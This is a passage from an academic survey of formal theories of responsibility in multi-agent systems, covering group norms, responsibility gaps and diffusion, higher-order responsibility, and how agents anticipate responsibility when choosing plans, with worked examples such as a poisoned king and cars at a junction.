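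Conte and Paolucci base responsibility on the power to prevent a harm rather than the power to cause it. When a child breaks something, a parent who could have prevented it is responsible, and the child may not be. They call the parent's responsibility "vicarious" and suggest that a designer or user might be responsible for an artificial agent in the same way. The power to prevent a harm includes foresight and authority as well as physical ability, so an agent that could not have foreseen the harm lacks part of what responsibility requires.

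The table compares the verdicts on the missing review, assuming that the agents knew their tasks except where stated, and that the chair had no reason to suspect C's failure.

| What happened | Accountable (Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum) | Socially responsible (Royakkers and colleagues) | Primarily responsible (Conte and Paolucci) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody told B about the task | Nobody, though the chair may be accountable for not informing B | B | The chair |
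| B delegated the task to C, which failed | Nobody for C's failure | B | C, and B if it could have foreseen the failure and stepped in |
| The chair saw B fail and did nothing | B | B | B and the chair |

Primary responsibility matches intuition best in the first and last rows. The chair is primarily responsible because it could have prevented the harm, and neither the plan nor the relations between roles can excuse the chair. An agent with no task can be primarily responsible for the same reason. If reviewer A noticed that B's papers were unread and could have helped, A is primarily responsible too. Primary responsibility alone cannot explain why the chair should complain to B before it complains to A.

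In Conte and Paolucci's account, an agent acquires task-based responsibility by accepting a role or committing itself to a particular task, and someone else then "counts upon" the agent to do the task. For example, when a committee chair counts upon agent B to review papers, the chair believes that B is obliged to review them and knows the chair is relying on it. The chair also wants B to fulfil the obligation and expects it to do so without further effort from the chair. If B fails, the chair loses the effort spent on finding B, the chance to use another reviewer, and whatever else depended on the reviews.

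These losses explain why a broken commitment matters even if B's help was never indispensable. But the definition makes B's responsibility depend too heavily on the chair's expectations. A chair that monitors B because it doubts that the reviews will arrive doesn't expect B to do the task without further cost. By the definition, it does not count upon B, so B would have no task-based responsibility. An organization would do better to treat reliance as a reason why failure is harmful and base responsibility on the obligation itself, as Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum do.

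The accounts also differ on how far a task extends. In the formal logic, a plan lists each action, so an agent's task is whatever the plan specifies. For Conte and Paolucci, the extent of a task depends on what people normally understand it to include. If Mary agrees to send a fax, she must also check that it went through and try again if it didn't. She doesn't have to call the recipient to ask whether it is legible unless she agreed to that too. By the same reasoning, B's task might include confirming that the chair has received its reviews. Software agents from different designers may not share such an understanding, which is a reason to write the details into the plan.

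The accounts differ most on when an agent must answer for a failure. Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum require an agent to be blameworthy before it is accountable. Conte and Paolucci treat accountability for a task as an obligation to explain why the task was not done and possibly to repair the consequences. Their approach is more practical when the facts are uncertain. If nobody told B about its papers, B does not deserve a sanction, but the committee may learn this only by asking B to explain. Under Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum's definition, the committee would first have to establish that B was blameworthy.

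Delegation can also make it hard to tell which agent to ask. Conte and Paolucci contrast organizations of equals with hierarchies where agents pass tasks down through several levels. Among equals, responsibility may be diluted because many agents share it. A hierarchy avoids this dilution but may hide responsibility, since outsiders cannot easily see which agent ended up with the task. The chair may know only that B's review is missing, and not that C exists. Conte and Paolucci suggest, but do not run, computer simulations to explore whether diluted or hidden responsibility is preferable for different kinds of tasks. A log of every delegation would let the chair find C, but the chair would still need a definition to decide whether B, C or both should answer for the review.

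## Groups and outcomes for which no one is responsible

The chair can use a log of delegations to find out which agent ended up with a task. The log is less helpful when a norm requires "the committee" to inform the authors by 1 June without specifying which member must act or bear the penalty.

*Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) distinguishes three sets of agents in a group norm. The addressees are the agents to whom the norm applies, the actors must do what it requires, and the responsibles must ensure compliance and may receive a sanction if the group violates the norm. A norm for a single agent usually puts that agent in all three sets, but the sets can differ. Compulsory schooling applies to children under 16, who must attend, while their parents take the blame for absences. If a removal company hires a subcontractor to move a piano,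 the company is the addressee and the responsible party, and the subcontractor is the actor.

The duty to act and the blame can each fall on every member, on a representative or on the group together. The table gives an example of each combination, adapted from Aldewereld and colleagues.

| Who must act | Each member answers | A representative answers | The whole group answers |
|---|---|---|---|
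| Each member | Reviewers must return their reviews by the deadline | Employees must do a task, but management takes the blame if it goes wrong | Every child must clean its own table, or the class misses its break |
| A representative | The group leader must submit a report, or every student fails | The secretary must take minutes, and the chairman answers for them | The child who broke the flowerpot must confess, or the class misses its break |
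| The group together | More than three children may not enter a shop together | PhD students must pack up their supervisor's things, or the supervisor takes the blame | The children must clean the classroom together, or the class misses its break |

These norms require different kinds of coordination. Reviewers can send their reviews at different times, but people lifting a table must all lift at once. If only one member needs to act, as when a project team has to file a meeting report, the members must decide who will do it.

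If the designer specifies in the norm which agents are responsible, the committee doesn't have to investigate on 2 June. But the designer may name agents that couldn't have done anything about the outcome. In the flowerpot example, the children lose their break because somebody else stayed silent. A designer might accept this to make the members put pressure on one another, which only works if they have some way of doing so.

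Royakkers and colleagues instead derive individual responsibilities from the collective obligation. The organization divides the collective task into subtasks and allocates them to roles, which gives the agents in those roles task-based responsibility. By definition, doing all the subtasks as planned guarantees the collective task, so if the group fails, at least one subtask was not done as planned.

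This method needs a sound plan. If nobody has divided up the task, the group has an obligation but no member has task-based responsibility for any part of it. If the plan is based on the false assumption that two good reviews will always agree, every agent may do its part and the authors may still hear nothing. We then have to ask what the members could have done, regardless of their tasks.

### What a group could have prevented

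A coalition is responsible for an outcome that occurred if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the outsiders did, and no smaller part of the coalition had such a strategy. Without the second condition, if reviewer B could have prevented the outcome alone, every group containing B would also be responsible. A program can check this condition by removing each member in turn and testing whether the remaining members could have prevented the outcome. It doesn't have to test smaller groups, because a group can do anything that a part of it can.

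*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) also requires the strategy to be uniform, so it cannot depend on information the members lack. The coalition's chance to prevent the outcome may have come at any point in the history.

Their main example is a poisoned king. Four guests, North, East, West and South, each carry a pill. North has 1 gram of poison and East has 3, while West has 3 grams of antidote and South has 5. One gram of antidote cancels one gram of poison, but an excess of 4 grams of either is fatal. North and East pass the king's cup first, then West and South, and no guest knows what the others do. All four drop in their pills, which leaves an excess of 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

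No guest could have guaranteed his survival alone, but four groups could have.

| Group | How it could have saved the king |
|---|---|
| West and South | West drops its pill and South doesn't |
| North and South | Neither drops its pill |
| East and South | Neither drops its pill |
| North, East and West | East drops its pill and the other two don't |

Each of these plans leaves an excess of at most 3 grams, whatever the other guests do. North and West, for example, could not have saved the king without East, because if they kept their pills, South's antidote alone might have killed him.

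Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility among the guests using the Shapley value, giving 1 to any coalition that contains a responsible group and 0 to the rest. If the guests join one by one in random order, South completes a responsible group when it joins second or third, so its share is 1/2. The others have 1/6 each. The shares add up to one if any group is responsible, so the system could use them to divide a fine. With a fine of 600 credits, South would pay 300 and each of the others 100.

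According to Yazdanpanah and colleagues, guests with more power have larger shares, but North has the same share as East with a third of the poison. The share measures how useful a guest would have been in preventing the death, not how much it put in the cup. Passive responsibility gives a stranger result, excusing both guests who brought poison and blaming both who brought the antidote. Given what the others did, either West or South could have saved the king by keeping its pill, but neither North nor East could.

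In another of their examples, a traveller in the desert dies of thirst after one enemy poisons the water in the traveller's canteen and a second enemy then empties it. Neither enemy could have guaranteed the traveller's survival, so each has a share of 1/2. A causal model gives the second enemy a degree of responsibility of 1 and the poisoner 0. As with Suzy and Billy's rocks, the equal shares are better for deterring such acts, and the causal model is better for explaining the death.

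Yazdanpanah and colleagues also claim that an agent's share for "murder or robbery" is the sum of its shares for each crime. This can't be right, because the agents' shares for each crime add up to one, so their shares for "murder or robbery" would add up to two. The method is also limited because it assumes a judge who knows the full history. They suggest studying judges with less information, such as a cautious judge who holds a group responsible only if it is responsible under every history the judge considers possible.

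### Gaps and diffusion

The king's death is an example of a responsibility gap, an avoidable bad outcome for which no individual agent is responsible under the definition in use. Diffusion of responsibility is the opposite problem, in which more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Philosophers also use "responsibility gap" for a separate issue, in which a machine that cannot bear responsibility causes harm.

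Most formal work on responsibility gaps uses counterfactual responsibility, which is group responsibility applied to a coalition of one. An agent is responsible in this sense only if, at some point, it alone had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. This condition is stricter than the one for passive responsibility.

Suppose two software agents, A and B, check an update to a chemical plant's controller. The update has a fault that will cause a leak. The agents vote at the same time on whether to stop or release the update. The table compares two voting rules.

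| Votes | Both must vote to stop the update | One vote to stop is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | No leak | No leak |
| A stop, B release | Leak, nobody responsible | No leak |
| A release, B stop | Leak, nobody responsible | No leak |
| Both release | Leak, nobody responsible | Leak, A and B responsible |

Under the first rule, neither agent can guarantee that the update stops, because the other might vote to release it. Every leak therefore leaves a responsibility gap, meaning that neither agent is responsible for it. Under the second rule, either agent could have prevented the leak alone, so responsibility is diffused between them.

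*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses real decisions with the same structure as the first rule. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution. The second rule resembles a case in which the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it.

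Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion as undesirable because each agent may blame the other or leave it to the other to act. A designer might still prefer the second rule for its redundancy, since one careful agent is enough to prevent a leak.

### Deciding in turn

Designers can reduce gaps by making agents act in a fixed order, with each knowing the earlier choices. If A votes first to stop the update, B can prevent the leak, and is responsible if it votes for release. But if A votes for release, there is still a gap, because B can no longer prevent the leak and A never had a vote that guaranteed safety.

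Who is responsible can depend on the order in which agents choose. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. They each choose red, white or blue without consulting the others, no two match, and the judges disqualify the team. Nobody is counterfactually responsible. If Ann had chosen first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both would be responsible for a disqualification. If Ann had chosen last, she could have matched either man, so she alone would be responsible. Having agents choose in order cannot remove diffusion that exists when they act simultaneously, because an agent that can prevent the outcome without knowing the others' choices can also prevent it when it knows them.

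A procedure without gaps or diffusion may still hold the wrong agent responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who brakes at a yellow light in front of a heavy lorry. The lorry cannot stop in time, whatever its driver does, and the vehicles collide. Only the car's driver is counterfactually responsible, because he could have prevented the collision by driving on. Yet he was trying to obey the law, and the definition ignores any earlier choice by the lorry driver to follow too closely.

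### When someone must answer for either decision

A stricter requirement is that somebody should be responsible whichever way a decision goes. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a yes-or-no procedure meets this requirement exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", in which every path reaches a point where one agent can guarantee either answer. Their theorem assumes that the agents know all the earlier steps, though they may act simultaneously within a step.

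One direction of the proof is easy, because an agent that could have guaranteed either answer could have prevented whichever one occurred, and is therefore responsible. The other direction is harder, but the examples show how ordinary procedures can leave no one responsible. To launch an American nuclear missile, the President must authorize it and two officers must turn keys at the same moment. If the missile launches, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If it doesn't, no one is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch alone.

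A decision procedure can allow delegation and still be an elected dictatorship. Naumov and Tao imagine a dean who may decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, so none is responsible for it. The dean is responsible for every result, including the committee's, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start.

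Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove a related theorem for procedures where agents take turns and know all earlier moves. Any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents, one is a dictator from the start. Together the two theorems imply that a yes-or-no procedure of this kind has no gaps if it has no diffusion.

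The converse is false, as the American veto shows. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. There is no gap, since Congress, treated as a single agent, can guarantee either result by itself. Before independence, some colonies let the English king veto any bill that their assembly passed. Neither the king nor the assembly was a dictator, but both were responsible for every law, since each could have blocked it.

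The requirement in these theorems is too strict for most norms, because nobody has to answer for compliance. The rule that one vote stops the update leaves no responsibility gap for leaks, even though neither agent is a dictator. It does leave a gap for the opposite mistake. If the update is sound and A stops it, nobody is responsible, because neither agent could have guaranteed its release. The strict requirement therefore matters when either answer may be wrong, as when a committee accepts or rejects papers.

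Gaps are also more common when agents lack information, as the agent at the locked safe does. Naumov and Tao show that once responsibility requires knowing which action would help, a dictator on every path is no longer enough to rule out gaps.

### Responsibility for a gap

One way to close a responsibility gap is to hold a group responsible. Another is to use contributive responsibility, which always applies to somebody when an outcome is avoidable and the agents' actions determine it. A third is to use higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the outcome. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* introduced higher-order gaps, and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies them for agents that each act once, in a fixed order.

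Let γ mean that the agents comply with the norm, and let vᵢ stand for the action of agent i. Agents act in the order 1 to n. Then agent i is responsible for a violation in the ordinary, first-order sense if

Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ.

In words, the agents violated the norm, but agent i had an action that would have guaranteed compliance, given what the earlier agents had done. There is a gap if the agents violated the norm and nobody is responsible:

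G = ¬γ ∧ ¬R₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₙ.

Second-order responsibility applies the same test to the gap:

Rᵢ² = G ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ ¬G.

Suppose again that stopping the update requires both agents' votes, and that A votes openly before B. If A votes for release, nobody has first-order responsibility for the leak. But by voting to stop, A could have guaranteed that either there was no leak or B was responsible for it. A therefore has second-order responsibility.

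Jiang and Naumov give an example similar to the workshop committee. If a reviewer doesn't review an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper, there is a gap, and the chair has second-order responsibility. If the chair is ill and nobody has appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap. According to *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a first-order gap often means that managers assigned tasks badly, and a second-order gap often means that the leadership never defined the managers' roles properly.

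Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, and compliance with the norm was possible, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n. The order needed depends on how early the agents' actions differ from a course of action that would have complied. If the two differ only in the last agent's action, that agent has first-order responsibility. If they first differ one agent earlier, the second order is enough, and so on back to the first agent. An earlier result for more general games gave a limit of 2ⁿ − 1, which for ten agents is 1,023 instead of 10.

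The next table applies the remedies to the rule under which both agents must vote to stop the update.

| Votes | First-order | Group | Contributive | Higher-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous: A stop, B release | Nobody | A and B together | B | Nobody |
| Simultaneous: both release | Nobody | A and B together | A and B | Nobody |
| A first: A stop, B release | B | B | B | Not needed |
| A first: A release, B stop | Nobody | A and B together | A | A |
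| A first: both release | Nobody | A and B together | A and B | A |

Group responsibility works worst in the first row. A voted to stop the update, but the group that could have prevented the leak includes A, and dividing the fine by Shapley value would make A pay half. Contributive responsibility correctly applies only to B. But it diffuses responsibility when both agents vote for release, and in a large organization it may apply to hundreds of agents.

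Higher-order responsibility can identify a single agent where the other remedies identify several, which Jiang and Naumov consider its main advantage over group responsibility. However, if the agents vote simultaneously, the gap remains at every order, because B may vote for release and A therefore cannot guarantee that somebody will be responsible. In the last row, B also escapes higher-order responsibility even though it voted to release a dangerous update. An agent would then have no reason to behave well once it knows that an earlier agent has made the violation certain.

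It is also unclear whether second-order responsibility deserves the same sanction as first-order responsibility, because a chair that failed to assign a paper did something different from a reviewer that ignored an assigned one. Higher-order responsibility is most useful for finding a fault in the organization, such as a missing assignment, that it can correct before the next deadline.

### Checking a procedure in advance

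A designer would like to know whether a procedure has gaps or diffusion before any agent uses it. In their two papers, Jiang and Naumov determine how hard it is to compute this when a logical formula describes the norm and each agent acts once, in a fixed order.

| Question about the procedure | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it free of diffusion? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it free of gaps? | Π₃ᵖ-complete |
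| Is it free of both? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is somebody always responsible at some order up to d? | Π₂d₊₁ᵖ-complete |

The subscript counts the alternating steps of "for every" and "there is". Showing that a procedure has no gaps takes three steps, because for every violation there must be an agent with an action that would have secured compliance for every choice of the later agents. Diffusion takes only two, because one must show that for every violation and every pair of agents, at least one of the pair had no such action. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest problems become harder with each added step.

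Checking for both gaps and diffusion is easier than checking for gaps alone, which Jiang and Naumov did not expect. A designer who wants to exclude both can therefore use a simpler test than one who would tolerate diffusion. Higher-order responsibility makes the problem harder, since each additional order adds two alternations.

These are worst cases, and they depend on how the designer describes the procedure. If the description lists every possible sequence of choices, the time a program needs to check for responsibility gaps grows only polynomially with the length of the list. When each agent chooses once between two options, the list has only eight entries for a committee of three, which is easy to check, but more than a billion for 30 agents.

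### Requirements that conflict

One might hope to find a better definition of responsibility that leaves no gaps and is also fair. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, investigate this by stating desirable properties as axioms and proving which can hold together. Three of the axioms are:

- Knowledge symmetry: an action counts equally in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart.
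- No responsibility voids: if an avoidable bad outcome occurs and only the agents' choices affected it, some group is at least partly responsible.
- No unavoidable responsibility: every group has a strategy at the start that guarantees it will bear no responsibility.

Hiller and colleagues prove that no measure of the kind they study satisfies all three. The conflict appears when two self-driving cars approach each other on a two-lane street. They pass safely if both move to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they crash. Neither knows the other's choice in time.

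Suppose the two cars crash. If there are no voids, at least one of them must be responsible for its choice, say moving left. By knowledge symmetry, that car is equally responsible for moving left when the other car also moves left and they pass safely. Nothing in the situation distinguishes left from right, so a measure that treats the two directions alike must also hold the car responsible for moving right, which leaves it no way to avoid responsibility.

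Hiller and colleagues compare three measures that give up different axioms:

- The likelihood measure counts how much an action raises the guaranteed probability of harm. If the second car happens to choose wrongly, it is fully responsible, and if it happens to choose correctly, it isn't responsible at all. This violates knowledge symmetry.
- The risk measure counts how much worse an action could turn out than the best alternative, in the least favourable case. Each car is fully responsible whichever way it moves, so responsibility is unavoidable.
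- The negligence measure subtracts the risk that the agent could not have avoided. Neither car is responsible, so a crash leaves a void.

Hiller and colleagues say that agents can always avoid responsibility under the likelihood measure. Their own definitions contradict this, because the second car must choose without knowing which direction is safe.

They also examine how to combine several choices into one figure for an agent or group. If the choices have values r₁ to rₖ, they recommend

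1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₖ).

For example, if an operator ignores a machine's warning and accepts a 90% risk of damage, that choice has a value of 0.9. Ignoring a second such warning raises the total to 0.99, and repairing the machine afterwards doesn't lower it. Hiller and colleagues prove that this is the only formula with four properties: each choice affects the total linearly, the order and identity of the agents make no difference, a choice with value 0 changes nothing, and a choice with value 1 makes the total 1.

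The chemical plant is an easier case than the two cars because voting to stop a faulty update is never worse than voting to release it. Under both the risk measure and the negligence measure, every agent that voted for release is fully responsible, and any agent that voted to stop bears no responsibility. The gap under the first voting rule comes from the strictness of counterfactual responsibility, so a different definition can close it. For the two cars, neither choice is better than the other, so a better definition alone cannot close the gap.

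A norm can assign responsibility without leaving a void, meaning an outcome for which no one is responsible. If every car must keep left, for example, a car that moves right is responsible for a crash and a car that keeps left is not. Any car can therefore avoid responsibility, and the verdict doesn't depend on anything the car could not have known. Hiller and colleagues' measures do not account for duties, so they cannot use norms this way, but designers of normative systems can write norms that prevent voids.

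## Choosing a plan by the responsibility it may bring

A rule that every car must keep left settles what a car should do when it meets another on a narrow street. Most norms leave agents more choice, so an agent has to choose a plan without knowing what the others will do. It can compare its plans by working out which could make it responsible for a violation.

### Checking a plan before acting

Parker and colleagues define this check for agents that know what every agent can do and what each action achieves, but not what the others intend. An agent may also be unsure of the starting situation. To check one of its plans against a norm, it takes four steps:

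1. List the starting situations it considers possible.
2. For each of them, list the plans that the other agents could follow.
3. Work out what would happen in each combination if it followed its own plan.
4. Wherever the result violates the norm, decide whether it would be responsible.

The agent anticipates responsibility under a plan if it would be responsible in at least one combination. The check works with active, passive or contributive responsibility. For passive responsibility, the agent looks for a combination in which its plan leads to a violation that another plan would have avoided, with the others acting the same way. If no such combination exists, the plan passes what we can call the passive test.

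A single combination, however unlikely, is enough for a plan to fail. Parker and colleagues also considered a version in which the agent must be responsible in every combination, but found little use for it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, prove a result that suggests a use. They distinguish general responsibility from specific responsibility for what happened on one occasion, and show that a group is generally responsible exactly when it would be specifically responsible on every course of events. A designer could use this to identify, before the system runs, the groups that will be responsible for an outcome however it comes about.

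### Two cars at a junction

In the main example of Parker and colleagues, a self-driving car approaches a junction. It knows that a second car is nearby, but not whether that car has already crossed. In each of two steps, a car can move or wait. If only one car moves, it crosses. If both move in the same step before either has crossed, they collide and neither can move again.

The table shows what happens to the first car. Parker and colleagues work through two of these cases, one where both cars move at once and one where both wait throughout. The other cases follow from their rules.

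| First car's plan | Second car moves at once | Second car waits, then moves | Second car waits throughout | Second car has already crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move at once | Collides | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Wait, then move | Crosses | Collides | Crosses | Crosses |
| Wait throughout | Doesn't cross | Doesn't cross | Doesn't cross | Doesn't cross |

The first norm is that the cars must never collide. Under this norm, the first car's only plan that passes the passive test is to wait throughout. If it plans to move at once, the second car may do the same, and they would collide. The first car could have avoided this by waiting for one step, so the plan fails. Waiting for one step and then moving also fails, because the second car might do that too, and the first car could then have avoided the collision by moving at once.

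Another norm is that the first car must eventually cross, which here means within two steps. Waiting throughout violates this norm in every column, so the car would be actively responsible and would know this in advance. The other two plans fail the passive test, because each can end in a collision that prevents the car from crossing when the other plan would have got it across. So all three plans fail the passive test for this norm. Allowing more steps would not help, because the second car could always make its first move at the same moment as the first car.

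The difficulty disappears if the first car can see that the second has already crossed. Only the last column then remains, and the car can move in either step without risking responsibility under either norm.

### Avoiding knowing active responsibility

Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has at least one plan under which it does not anticipate agentive responsibility, their term for knowing active responsibility. An agent has agentive responsibility only if its actions guarantee the violation in every starting situation it considers possible.

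The proof considers two cases. If some combination of a starting situation and everyone's plans avoids the violation, the agent can choose its own plan from that combination, which does not guarantee the violation. If no combination avoids the violation, it is inevitable, so nobody is responsible for it.

The result does not hold for active responsibility without knowledge. The earlier agent that can try one three-digit code on a safe containing a patient's medicine is a counterexample. Whichever code it enters, it guarantees the patient's death in 999 of the 1,000 situations it considers possible, so it anticipates active responsibility under every plan. It never anticipates active responsibility with knowledge, because each code is correct in one of those situations.

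Parker and colleagues suggest that designers could use the theorem to verify that an agent will never be actively responsible for violating some value. This would be a weak guarantee, because a plan meets the standard as long as things could turn out well, even if that depends on luck or on somebody else's care. At the junction, a car that drives straight in does not anticipate active responsibility for a collision, because the second car might wait. The passive test is much stricter, and Parker and colleagues regard it as the most important of their forward-looking notions.

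### Coordinating without communication

Their theorem about groups concerns agents that share a goal. If every agent follows a plan that passes the passive test for failing to reach the goal, the agents reach it whenever some joint plan could have done so. They don't need to communicate, and no single agent needs to be able to guarantee success.

An example that Parker and colleagues use for another purpose illustrates the theorem. Two agents each stand next to a table, which they can lift or leave alone, and the goal is to have both tables in the air. Doing nothing fails the test for the first agent because, if the second lifts its table, the first could have prevented the failure by lifting its own. Lifting passes because the agents then fail only if the second does nothing, in which case the first could not have prevented the failure. The same reasoning applies to the second agent, so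 both lift their tables.

The first agent might not know whether the second is at the other table or the same one, but this doesn't affect its choice. If both are at the same table, nobody can lift the other table, so failure is inevitable and doesn't count against either plan.

The proof uses the fact that somebody is always contributively responsible for an avoidable outcome. Suppose the agents fail although they could have succeeded.

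1. Some agent is then contributively responsible. It belongs to a coalition whose actions guaranteed the failure, but the other members' actions alone did not.
2. So there is a combination of actions by this agent and the outsiders that would have led to success.
3. Imagine that the outsiders do their part of this combination, while the agent keeps to its original plan. The agents still fail, because the coalition's actions guarantee failure whatever the outsiders do.
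4. In this imagined case, the agent could have prevented the failure by switching to its part of the successful combination. It is therefore passively responsible, so its plan fails the passive test.

This contradicts the assumption that every plan passed. The last three steps also show that an agent anticipates contributive responsibility exactly when it anticipates passive responsibility. When three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, each is contributively but not passively responsible afterwards. Beforehand, each man has to consider that only one of the others may push, and that he could then save the car by not pushing. He would therefore rule out the same plans whether he wanted to avoid contributive or passive responsibility.

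Parker and colleagues also prove that if an agent has a plan it knows will guarantee the goal, the plans that pass the passive test are exactly the ones that guarantee it, so an agent using the test will choose one of them. Under the norm against collisions, for example, waiting throughout is the only plan that guarantees compliance, and so the only one that passes.

The theorem about groups has two demanding conditions. First, every agent must choose its plan by the test, including any outsider whose actions could affect the result, because a single careless agent can make the others fail. Second, every agent must have a plan that passes, which De Giacomo and colleagues call a dominant plan. Lifting a table is dominant because it never makes success less likely. Coordination is fairly easy when every agent has such a plan.

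### When every choice fails the test

The following example does not come from Parker and colleagues. Two robots carrying a long table come to a pillar. Each has to pass it on the left or the right, and they cannot communicate. They succeed if they choose the same side; otherwise the table hits the pillar.

| | Second robot goes left | Second robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot goes left | They pass | The table hits the pillar |
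| First robot goes right | The table hits the pillar | They pass |

If the first robot goes left, the second may go right, and then the first could have prevented the accident by going right too. Likewise, if the first robot goes right, the second may go left, and then the first could have prevented the accident by going left. Both choices fail the passive test, and the same is true for the second robot.

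The theorem doesn't help the robots choose a side because neither robot has a plan that meets the theorem's condition, although they could easily succeed. Knowing active responsibility doesn't help either. Neither choice guarantees an accident, so a robot would not anticipate this kind of responsibility whichever side it chose, and both choices would be acceptable by this standard.

The robots could solve the problem with a norm that everyone passes on the left, provided that each expects the other to follow it. The first robot would then rule out the possibility that the second goes right, so going left would pass the test and going right would fail. Parker and colleagues' model does not allow this, because for simplicity its agents treat every plan of the others as possible. They suggest adding beliefs about what the others are likely to do, which the earlier logic of Lorini, Longin and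 Mayor already includes. The guarantee would then depend on those beliefs being true.

### How hard the check is

The number of combinations grows quickly. If ten other agents each choose between two actions in each of five steps, there are more than a quadrillion combinations for every starting situation. A program may not have to examine them all, since one combination and one better alternative are enough to show that a plan fails. The table compares what Parker and colleagues prove about attributing responsibility after the event and anticipating it under a given plan.

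| Kind of responsibility | After the event | Before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Contributive | In Σ₂ᵖ | NP-complete |
| Active | Two calls to an NP solver | In Δ₂ᵖ |
| Knowing active | In Δ₂ᵖ | In Δ₂ᵖ |

A problem is in Δ₂ᵖ if a program could solve it in polynomial time with the help of a solver for NP problems. Anticipating contributive responsibility may be easier than attributing it, even though the agent knows less, because the program can check for passive responsibility instead of searching through coalitions.

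An agent also has to find a plan that would not make it anticipate passive responsibility. Parker and colleagues expect that deciding whether some plan would make the agent anticipate it is NP-complete. Deciding whether some plan would not is probably harder. This problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, because there must be a plan such that, for every combination, the agent could not have done better.

Parker and colleagues propose using existing planners, which are programs that search for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Most planners accept problems written in PDDL, a standard language for this purpose. For the passive test, the designer gives the planner two copies of the agents' world and lets it choose everyone's actions in both, under three conditions:

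- The other agents do the same things in both copies.
- In the first copy, the agent follows the plan it is checking, and a violation occurs.
- In the second copy, the agent can do anything, and no violation occurs.

If the planner finds a solution, the plan fails, because the solution describes a violation that the agent could have prevented. If the planner shows that no solution exists, the plan passes for that starting situation.

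The planner has to repeat this for every starting situation the agent considers possible. An agent that is unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a million such situations. PDDL also doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another, which rules out some complicated norms. Parker and colleagues still think it can express the vast majority of realistic ones. They provide sample code but don't test how quickly planners solve such problems or how well agents perform when they choose plans this way.

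### Several norms at once

At the junction, the only plan that passes the test for collisions is the worst one for getting across, so an agent subject to both norms needs a way to combine them. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) extend responsibility anticipation to several goals or values, which can include norms. They also replace fixed plans with strategies, so an agent can react to what it sees.

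The designer sorts the values into priority levels. The agent compares two outcomes by counting how many values each satisfies at the highest level, and uses the lower levels only to break ties.

The example is Anna, a robot that cleans a shopping centre. She has five equally important jobs: watering the plants, emptying the bins, cleaning the windows, collecting the litter and sweeping the floor. A customer called Ben may help or get in her way, for instance by standing in front of a bin.

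Suppose Anna had time either to water the plants or to empty the bins, but did neither. Applied to each failure separately, the definition for single values makes her responsible for both, because she could have prevented either one. This seems too harsh, since she could not have done both jobs. Parker and colleagues hold her responsible for a set of failures only if a single alternative strategy would have prevented all of them. If she left two jobs undone but finished a third that she would not have done under the alternative, they also count the third as compensation.

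When Anna evaluates a strategy in advance, she considers the worst responsibility it could bring in a single course of events. Pooling the failures from different courses of events would be a mistake. Suppose one strategy always completes four jobs, though which four depends on Ben, and another always completes the same three. Across all courses of events, the first could leave her responsible for three different jobs, and the second for only two. Pooling would therefore favour the second strategy, although the first always completes more jobs.

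### Which excuses to accept

Anna may have an excuse for a failure if her strategy would have done better than the alternative had Ben acted differently. Parker and colleagues consider requiring the excuse to be as weighty as the failure, but reject this because of cases like the one below. The table shows how many of three jobs Anna completes.

| Anna's strategy | Ben's first strategy | Ben's second strategy | Ben's third strategy |
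|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If Anna chooses her second strategy and Ben chooses his first, she completes three fewer jobs than she would have with her first. Her best excuse is that her second strategy would have completed two more jobs than her first if Ben had chosen his third. This excuse is not enough under the stricter rule, so she should have preferred her first strategy to her second. Likewise, she should prefer her second to her third and her third to her first, so no strategy is acceptable.

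Parker and colleagues therefore accept any case in which the agent's strategy would have done even slightly better. This avoids the circularity, but it also lets Anna excuse three unfinished jobs by describing a far-fetched situation in which she would have completed one more.

### Regret and dominated strategies

The main theorems relate responsibility to two standard ideas from decision theory. An agent's regret is the difference between the outcome it got and the best one available given what the others did. A non-dominated strategy is what De Giacomo and colleagues call best-effort, meaning that no alternative improves on it. Parker and colleagues prove three results:

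- A strategy minimises anticipated passive responsibility exactly when it minimises the agent's worst possible regret.
- A strategy minimises anticipated inexcusable responsibility exactly when it is non-dominated.
- There is always a strategy that does both.

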